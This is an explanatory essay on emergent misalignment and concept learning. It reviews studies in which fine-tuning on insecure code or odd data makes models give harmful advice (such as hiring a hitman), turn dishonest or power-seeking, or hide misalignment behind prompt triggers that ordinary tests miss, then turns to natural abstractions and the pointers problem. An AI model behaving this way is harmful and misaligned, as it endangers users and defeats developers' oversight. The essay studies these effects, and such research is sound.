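Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe a case they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with a program, and the answer was code with an undisclosed security flaw. For example, one answer copied a file as requested, then gave everybody permission to change it.

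Afterwards the model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks. It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The share was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model, and much lower for weaker models.

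At least two rules fit the 6,000 examples: "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general". As with "red" and "smooth cube", no training example separates them, because every example is a request for code. The researchers had expected the model to learn only the first rule.

Whether the broad rule is shorter than the narrow one depends on which concepts the learner already has. If it has a concept of harm, the broad rule is just "answer harmfully", while the narrow rule, "answer harmfully if the request is for code, and normally otherwise", adds a condition and a second outcome, as quus does. But a flawed program and a recommendation to hire a hitman have almost nothing in common on the surface, so a learner without a concept that covers both would need a long list to state the broad rule. For that learner, "write code with these few kinds of flaw" would be much shorter.

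The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Models trained on this version or on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned to a similar degree. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. Another explanation is that the model already followed the rule "give users what they ask for", which fits every example in the teaching version, so it had little to learn about how to behave elsewhere.

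This control has not always given the same result. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated it on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller model from Alibaba. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the teaching version, the reverse of the expected result. A more sensitive measurement did show a small difference in the expected direction, because the first step of training on the insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the teaching version did. So apparent intent may affect what a model learns without always showing in its answers, at least in a model of this size.

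### The narrow solution and the general one

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two rules directly in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), models reach the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability.

Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice doesn't produce a narrow solution to compare with, so researchers have to force one. A natural way is to add a penalty whenever the model's answers outside the chosen domain differ from its answers before fine-tuning. Researchers can then compare how much each solution changes the weights, measured by the norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. A solution is efficient if a change with a small norm greatly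 reduces the training loss, and stable if the loss stays low under small disturbances to the weights.

Neither measure counts the symbols in a rule, but both have a connection with description length. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the original model, and the sender transmits only the change in the weights, Δ. If their code treats the change to each weight as a draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the message costs

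‖Δ‖² / (2σ² ln 2) bits,

plus an amount that is the same for every Δ sent at the same precision. With σ = 0.1, a change of norm 1 costs 72 bits and a change of norm 2 costs 289 (the norms are invented). Stability saves bits as well. If the loss tolerates errors twice as large, the sender can round every weight twice as coarsely, which saves one bit per weight.

So a general solution with a smaller norm and greater stability has a shorter description in this code. But the code describes a change to one particular model, and starting from another model or from random weights could reverse the ranking. The length also depends on the choice of code. Shrinking every weight by 1% takes a few words to state in English, but in a large model it has a long description in this code. Efficiency and stability are therefore best understood as description length relative to the pretrained weights, in a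 code that favors small changes.

Other experiments also suggest that the narrow solution is hard to reach or to keep. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice while varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They hoped some runs would settle on a solution that fitted the advice equally well and did less damage elsewhere, but found no strong example. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that suppressing the internal features behind misalignment during training worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment came back with continued training.

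Nadaf looked for a flat direction in the loss, along which the weights could move toward the general solution without affecting anything else, and didn't find one. The loss curved about seven times as sharply along the directions in which this kind of fine-tuning moves the weights as along random directions. This rules out the simplest explanation of why the general solution is easy to reach, which is that such a flat direction leads to it. Nadaf measured the curvature before fine-tuning, so the result doesn't contradict a claim about how stable the solution is afterward.

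### Old names for birds

Harmless lessons can also change a model's behavior far beyond their topic. In December 2025, a team that again included Betley reported several datasets that had this effect. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known of these cases, in which the team fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds and it began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century.

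Training data that uses old names for birds fits both the rule "use the old names for birds" and the rule "answer as someone from the 19th century would". The second rule has consequences for medicine, politics and travel, so writing it out in full would take an encyclopedia. But a model trained on many old books presumably already has some representation of how people wrote at the time. The second rule can then be described by reference to that representation, while the first would need both the old names and a restriction to birds.

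The wider rule seems almost reasonable in the case of bird names, since a person who met someone using only such names might also wonder what century they came from. Other cases are harder to explain this way. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences. Of their coherent answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 5.9% were misaligned, more than the 4.0% an earlier study found after training on insecure code. Zhang and colleagues trained models on real chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated answers caused some.

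In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied such side effects more systematically, pushing models toward each of 24 traits in turn and measuring what happened to the other 23. The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (which has had no training as an assistant), and Nvidia's larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Fine-tuning on 50 examples of cooperative behavior made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests and more punitive. Training a model to claim that it is sentient often made it more power-seeking. On average, the side effects were about a quarter as large as the intended change. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, so single results could be due to chance, though they stress those that appeared in all three models.

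Ye and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that a set of training data on business skills made its model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this after releasing the model.

### Explaining the behavior away

If a request for insecure code can keep the lesson narrow, developers might add such a request on purpose. Two groups published this idea, called inoculation prompting, in October 2025. During fine-tuning, the prompt tells the model to show the unwanted behavior, and developers remove that instruction when people use the model.

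A developer may want to teach a model to write in capital letters, but have only training answers that are in both capitals and Spanish. If every training prompt includes the instruction "always answer in Spanish", the model would produce Spanish anyway, so the examples mainly teach it to use capitals. Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that the instruction works only if it describes the unwanted behavior. They suggest that it narrows the gap between what the model would already do and what the examples show, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's behavior in general.

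The two-part code gives a similar account. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new disposition takes 1,000 bits to describe. If it saves half a bit per example, it shortens the total description after 2,000 examples, so a model trained on 6,000 should adopt it. If an instruction already makes the answers likely, the disposition might save only a twentieth of a bit per example. It would then need 20,000 examples, more than the model has. This account also fits a finding by Wichers and colleagues, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), that the more strongly an instruction drew out the unwanted behavior before training, the less of it remained afterwards.

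The method has drawbacks. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, inoculating against Spanish also affected how much the models learned to write in capitals, for reasons they couldn't explain. Wichers and colleagues point out that if little of what the model learns with the instruction carries over to prompts without it, the model may lose the wanted behavior too. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a removable set of extra weights. The basic version of this adapter method suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than an instruction did.

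It is also unclear whether the unwanted behavior is gone. Tan and colleagues think inoculated models may learn to show it only when something in the prompt triggers it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that common remedies can leave emergent misalignment in place but visible only with such triggers. The model would then have learned the rule "behave badly if the prompt looks like the training prompts". That rule is narrower than "behave badly", but a developer who tests only ordinary prompts can't tell a model that follows it from one that never behaves badly.

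### Personas, data or measurement?

Researchers disagree about why these lessons spread. One popular explanation is that models learn to represent many kinds of speaker, or personas, from their training text. On this account, fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a malicious persona, which also affects the model's answers to unrelated questions, such as those about husbands or boredom. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such personas in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Artificially activating a single feature in an ordinary model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that matched these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

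Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct are more direct evidence that the structure exists before fine-tuning. He had the model process the same answers twice, after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity must come from the description of the speaker. These differences were similar across four unrelated domains. Removing them from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

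But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior. Perhaps the intervention was too crude, or perhaps the model couldn't easily give bad advice without imitating a reckless speaker. Nadaf also used a model already trained as an assistant, so his results don't show that the structure comes from pretraining. Betley and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They found emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model without such training, although they had to put their questions inside a programming task because the model answered everything with code.

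*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), disputes the persona explanation and emphasizes the training data. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test questions was to the average training prompt in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the closer questions drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve pairings of a dataset with a Qwen, Gemma or Olmo model. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into computer code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

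When Li and colleagues told a model to be evil, its answers showed no such pattern. They infer that fine-tuning doesn't switch the model to an evil persona. This is a good argument against a complete switch, but a persona could be stronger in some contexts than others. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) takes roughly this view. In its experiments, models learned a lesson under a particular opening phrase, and the lesson spread further if the model's persona under that phrase was close to its usual one. Moving the two personas closer together made later lessons spread more widely. Both accounts explain the spread by what the model already represents as similar, and they differ mainly on whether those similarities are between speakers or between prompts.

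Fine-tuning on any subject could also weaken a model's earlier safety training, which would help to explain the misaligned answers after lessons on chemistry and aesthetics. Likewise, Hunter and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B drifted toward the version without assistant training, whichever trait they targeted. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because insecure code also had a much larger effect than secure code on the model that had no safety training to forget. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests another kind of damage, in which a model's personas become coarser and less consistent.

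Some of the effect may come from how it is measured. Nadaf notes that Betley's team found 20% misaligned answers on their eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single misalignment rate depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned, and it can reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behavior. The paper still finds that such rates capture the overall size of the effect reasonably well.

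Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with bad financial advice. An apparent quick recovery, after 40 examples of good advice, largely disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths of the good and bad answers. The good answers had originally been much longer. By late 2026, several groups had reproduced emergent misalignment, mostly in open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters. How large the effect is and how easily it can be reversed are much less certain.

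### Cheap for which learner?

On the predictive reading, a learner that favors simple rules will arrive at the intended extension. A model fine-tuned on insecure code may well favor simple rules, but which rules are simple for it depends on the representations it already has. The simplest extension was often "behave badly", while the researchers expected "write insecure code". The predictive reading can still be true of other lessons, where a model's representations happen to group cases as its trainers do.

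To test the claim that models learn the simplest extension of a lesson, researchers need a measure of simplicity they can take before training. If "simplest" just means whatever the model ends up learning, no experiment could prove the claim wrong. Li and colleagues' distances are one such measure, and they predict fairly well which questions a lesson will affect. They don't measure which of two rules is shorter, so they support the claim only indirectly.

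Predicting side effects from a description of the data is much harder. Ye and colleagues built 6,575 datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in some unexpected way. Machine learning researchers who read samples from 64 of these picked out an actual side effect in 63% of trials, when guessing would have given 50%. A leading language model did so in 86%. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts of the side effects of fine-tuning had a correlation of about 0.35 with what happened. Fine-tuning other models on the same examples predicted the side effects much better, with a correlation of 0.71. The extensions that come easily to one model therefore seem to come easily to others too, even when nobody can identify them by reading the examples. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) also finds that, across model families, a trait's frequency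 in a new domain rises in a regular way with its frequency in the training domain.

A model can extend the same lesson differently depending on how people teach it, so its existing representations can't be all that matters. Hunter and colleagues also trained the same models toward the same traits by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of having it imitate examples. The side effects of the two methods correlated at only 0.42.

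## Do people and AI systems find the same concepts simple?

Whether a fine-tuned model reaches the extension people intended depends on how closely its categories resemble theirs. We can make this more precise with conditional complexity. Let A be a system's ontology, or stock of basic categories. K(c|A) is the length of the shortest program that computes the concept c when the program can use everything in A for free. If H is the human ontology, then K(c|H) is the length of the same concept for people, and

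K(c|A) ≤ K(c|H) + K(H|A) + e,

where K(H|A) is the length of the shortest definition of the human categories in the system's terms, and e is a small constant. To see why, take the shortest program that builds H from A, and follow it with the shortest program that computes c from H. Together they compute c from A, and e covers the instruction to run one after the other. If a system can define the human categories briefly, every concept that is short for people is also fairly short for the system.

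### A machine with an odd feature

Suppose the warehouse buys a sorting machine. Like the workers, it registers whether an object is a cube, whether it is smooth and whether it is dark. But instead of color, it registers whether the object is "odd", meaning that it has exactly one or all three of the features red, cube and smooth. The machine loses no information this way, because color can be worked out from the other readings. For example, an odd object that is both smooth and a cube must be red.

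We can give the workers and the machine each a language made up of their own four features plus "not", "and", "or" and "xor" ("exactly one of the two"). Each language has eight symbols, so each symbol takes three bits. In the machine's language, "red" is written "xor odd xor cube smooth".

| Rule | Length for the workers | Length for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| red | 3 bits | 15 bits |
| smooth cube | 9 bits | 9 bits |
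| odd | 15 bits | 3 bits |

The red rule is still six bits shorter than the smooth-cube rule for the workers, so the red egg is a dax. For the machine, the smooth-cube rule is six bits shorter than the red rule, and it is the shortest rule that fits the labels. The machine would therefore reject the red egg at odds of 64 to 1, the same odds that favored accepting it.

Defining all four of the workers' features takes the machine 3 + 3 + 3 + 15 = 24 bits. If we ignore e, the inequality therefore allows "red" to take up to 27 bits. "Red" takes only 15 bits because the machine doesn't need the other three definitions.

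Applying the inequality in both directions also limits how much the gap between two rules can change from one ontology to the other. Apart from small constants, the change is at most K(H|A) + K(A|H). Here that limit is 48 bits, and the actual change is 12 bits. Like the invariance theorem's limit for reference machines, this limit is too loose to settle disputes between short rules.

A system that can predict what the workers will say has another way to name their concepts. It can use the short program "whatever the workers would call a dax", however strange the system's other features are. But this program computes how the workers apply the label, as the human simulator does, so it counts a white object under the red lamp as a dax. To name the concept itself, a program would have to find the part of the model that represents the workers' idea of a dax, and then specify what in the world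 that idea is about. A human concept may therefore seem easy for a language model to express when only the labeling practice is easy to express.

### Natural abstractions

A better reason K(H|A) might be small is that people and AI systems live in the same world. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis, and he states it in two parts in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). First, the information about a system that matters far away from it is usually much smaller than a full description of the system. For example, anyone predicting where a thrown chair will land needs its speed and direction but not the position of every atom. Second, many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries of this information, which are the high-level concepts people use. A short summary for the Topos Institute limits the claim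 to "most human concepts".

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when such concepts can be translated. A latent variable is something that an agent infers instead of observing directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as two separate portions of a gas. A latent variable Λ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know Λ, learning about one part gives no further information about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
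- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in either portion, and once we know the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one portion reveal almost nothing about those in the other.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

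The "if" part holds because Bob's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. If Alice can work out her latent from either part alone, it belongs to what the two parts have in common, so Bob's latent determines it. The "only if" part holds because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. X₁ qualifies because once he knows it, learning about it again gives no further information, and the same goes for X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so her latent must be a function of each part alone.

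If the conditions hold only approximately, the result still holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Each batch has a majority of heads or tails. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

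The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it is short. An enormous table giving Alice's value for each of Bob's would satisfy it, so K(c|A) could still be large. The agents also have to agree on what they are predicting and on how to divide it into parts, and some situations have no natural latent.

Natural latents give a reason to prefer "green" to "grue" that doesn't depend on vocabulary, but only in some cases. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the colors of two patches of one stone, and people find both green and blue stones before and after 2100. The stone's color is a natural latent, but whether it is grue is not, because even if we know a stone is grue, its patches could both be green or both be blue, so seeing one still helps predict the other. But if each observation also includes the date when someone first saw the stone, the natural latent is the color together with the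 date. "Grue or bleen" together with the date carries the same information, so the theorem treats the two as equivalent and can't determine which people meant by "green".

### Do models converge?

Wentworth and Lorell cite the similarity between neural networks as evidence that concepts converge in practice. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the best-known statement of this idea, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

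Huh and colleagues tested this with pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model represents each picture as a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each picture, the researchers found the ten other pictures with the most similar lists. They then found the ten captions with lists most similar to that of the picture's own caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten pictures. The alignment score is the share that matched, averaged over all the pictures. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, or fewer than two matches in ten. With 1,024 pictures, chance would give about 0.01. The researchers left open whether 0.16 counts as strong alignment.

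"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks' representations to converge. First, the more tasks a representation has to work for, the fewer representations will do. Second, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation. Third, networks are biased toward the simplest representation that fits, and the paper suggests that this bias is stronger in larger networks.

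They also described an idealized case in which convergence is exact. Certain learners judge two observations to be similar by how often they occur close together, compared with how often they would by chance:

similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + constant.

If pictures and words both record every event in the world without losing anything, these probabilities are the same for both, so the similarities are too. Huh and colleagues got roughly the same arrangement of colors from how often the colors occur together in images, from language models, and from human perception. This is some evidence that people and machines find similar color concepts simple. But real pictures and sentences lose information. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", or words the experience of a total solar eclipse. They add that researchers often try to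 build systems that think like people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that bigger networks can score higher by chance. Some measures give unrelated representations a higher score when the lists of numbers are longer. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones.

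After this correction, the correlation between the language models' ability and CKA, a measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities at once, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which things are near one another but not on the distances between them.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argued that even the agreement about neighbors is coarse. In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may both pick the only other car as a neighbor because nothing closer is available. In a larger one, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a car of the same make. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score for the ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision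 models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so a larger collection doesn't by itself eliminate agreement. Scores were stable when the comparison used the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten.

Longer captions improved agreement between vision and language models only up to around 100 to 250 words per picture, and it remained well below the agreement between two vision models. Recent language models also agreed with vision models less than the earlier trend predicted from their scores on reasoning tests.

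Both criticisms are open to dispute. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that correcting the best match across all layers can remove a trend found at particular layers. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and alignment from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, so they consider it an open question whether the whole pattern converges. They also attribute the drop in larger collections at least partly to scale, because the ten nearest neighbors there are much closer together.

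*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looks for a pattern across the whole dataset by joining all the items into a tree with the shortest possible links. According to Shi and colleagues, it finds that the trees converge. But in the pairs of models they studied, about 88% of the links that two trees shared joined an item to its nearest neighbor, so the trees add little to the evidence from nearest neighbors.

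Part of the disagreement is about what "the same representation" means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge whether the Platonic hypothesis is true until someone specifies which differences between representations to ignore. Almost any two representations match on a small sample if we ignore too many differences, while networks of different sizes can't match if we ignore too few. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity between two models doesn't establish what either represents, and suggests looking at how models use their representations in tasks.

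If most models group cars with cars, a system is unlikely to extend "car" to sandwiches. But this coarse agreement is less helpful for disputed cases such as the red egg or the first beanbag chair. These often lie near a concept's boundary, and two models can draw that boundary differently even if they agree about nearly all neighbors in a small collection. The models also learned from overlapping material that people wrote and photographed, so their agreement is weaker evidence that any mind would arrive at the same concepts.

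### Chess concepts that people lacked

AlphaZero, a system from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched it for concepts that people didn't have. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, and looked for the direction v with the smallest

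|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

that met the constraints defining the concept. Minimizing this sum tends to set most of the numbers to zero, so the researchers were looking for concepts that are simple in AlphaZero's own terms. Many of these were about plans, which unfold over a sequence of moves, and not about a single position.

The researchers then kept only concepts that passed two tests. A concept had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. It also had to be teachable, meaning another AI system without the concept could learn it and do better at a related task.

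Four leading grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. In one position, most players would continue attacking on the king's side by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. After seeing AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters found its preferred moves more often than before.

Like the observer in the warehouse, the grandmasters had to work out a concept from examples without a definition. Their improvement suggests that people with the right background can learn to use some concepts that are simple for AlphaZero. It doesn't show that the grandmasters would extend the concepts to every new position as AlphaZero does. The experiment also can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people can't learn, because the teachability test removed concepts that were hard to teach.

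Vision models can also differ from people on familiar objects. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that people organize concepts at several levels, from fine distinctions to very broad ones, and that vision models don't capture all of these levels. They trained one model to imitate people's judgments of similarity, then used it to adjust other vision models, which made those models agree with people better. This is a practical way to reduce K(H|A), but because it relies on human judgments, it may also pass on mistakes that most people make.

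### Marriage, rudeness and harm

The studies of alignment by Huh, Gröger, Koepke and their colleagues compared models on pictures, video or sound and the words that describe them, so they are weak evidence about concepts such as "rude", "married" or "harm". We have little reason to expect a mind that has never encountered people to have a short description of rudeness. Similarly, the experiments on human learners tested how people combine shapes and colors, not which values they find basic.

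Culture-bound concepts could still be natural latents in a world that contains the culture. Whether two people are married affects the public register, their tax returns and what their neighbors say. We could work out whether they are married from any one of these, and once we know, the tax return does little more to help us predict what the neighbors will say. A system that predicts a society well would therefore probably have a variable close to "married".

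But that variable may track what people treat as a marriage. Suppose a man marries a second wife in a country that forbids this, and nobody there knows about the first. The register and tax returns list the couple as married, and the neighbors believe they are, but the marriage is void under the country's own rules. The natural latent over this evidence groups them with married couples, while the concept of marriage excludes them. So a system that converges on a natural latent can learn how people apply a label instead of the concept itself.

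This is probably a bigger problem for evaluative concepts. Someone can check whether a marriage is void by looking up the rules and the earlier wedding. But if everyone in a society denies that slander is harmful, nearly everything people say and do there will fit a concept of harm that leaves slander out. A system could predict all of it and still be wrong about harm. If a second society condemned slander, the system could learn both practices without learning which, if either, is right.

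Even within one society, people care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI system has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

### What a concept points to

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) explains why knowing people's concepts isn't enough. People mostly care about things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. In the essay's simplified picture, a person acts to maximize the expected value of a function u, whose inputs are latent variables in her own model of the world. But she wants the world to be a certain way, not just to believe that it is. For example, she may care whether a man who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even though she will never find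 out.

Suppose an AI system shows a woman pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. One world contains a massacre, but none of the pictures show it, so she ranks that world as high as a similar one without a massacre. If she ranks a world lower when a picture shows mass graves, the system may conclude that she wants massacres kept out of the news. It has then learned what affects her estimate of how good a world is rather than what makes a world good.

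Asking her to rank the system's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this. She can't foresee all the consequences of an action, and some actions don't fit into her model of the world at all. Wentworth suggests that a premodern person would have had this difficulty with genetic engineering.

He defines the pointers problem as the question of what, if anything, in the world or in another agent's model corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "corresponds" means. "Tree" is an easy case because trees are a repeating pattern, so even an alien could notice that studying one tree provides information about others. "Ghost" probably corresponds to nothing, in which case it is unclear what a system should do for somebody who cares about the happiness of ghosts. The system would make false predictions if it used her model of the world, but a better model could contain nothing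 that her values apply to.

The theorem about natural latents gives a partial answer. If the person's concept of a tree is natural, and the system's variables account for the same parts of the world, the theorem guarantees that those variables determine whether something is a tree. Someone still has to find the function from those variables to her concept, and the shortest function that fits her labels may instead compute whether she would believe that something is a tree.

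One variable in a person's model can also correspond to several in the system's. For example, someone who lived before modern surgery would have had a single variable for "dead". Her model doesn't distinguish the heart stopping from the brain dying, so the system can't use it to determine which she cared about.
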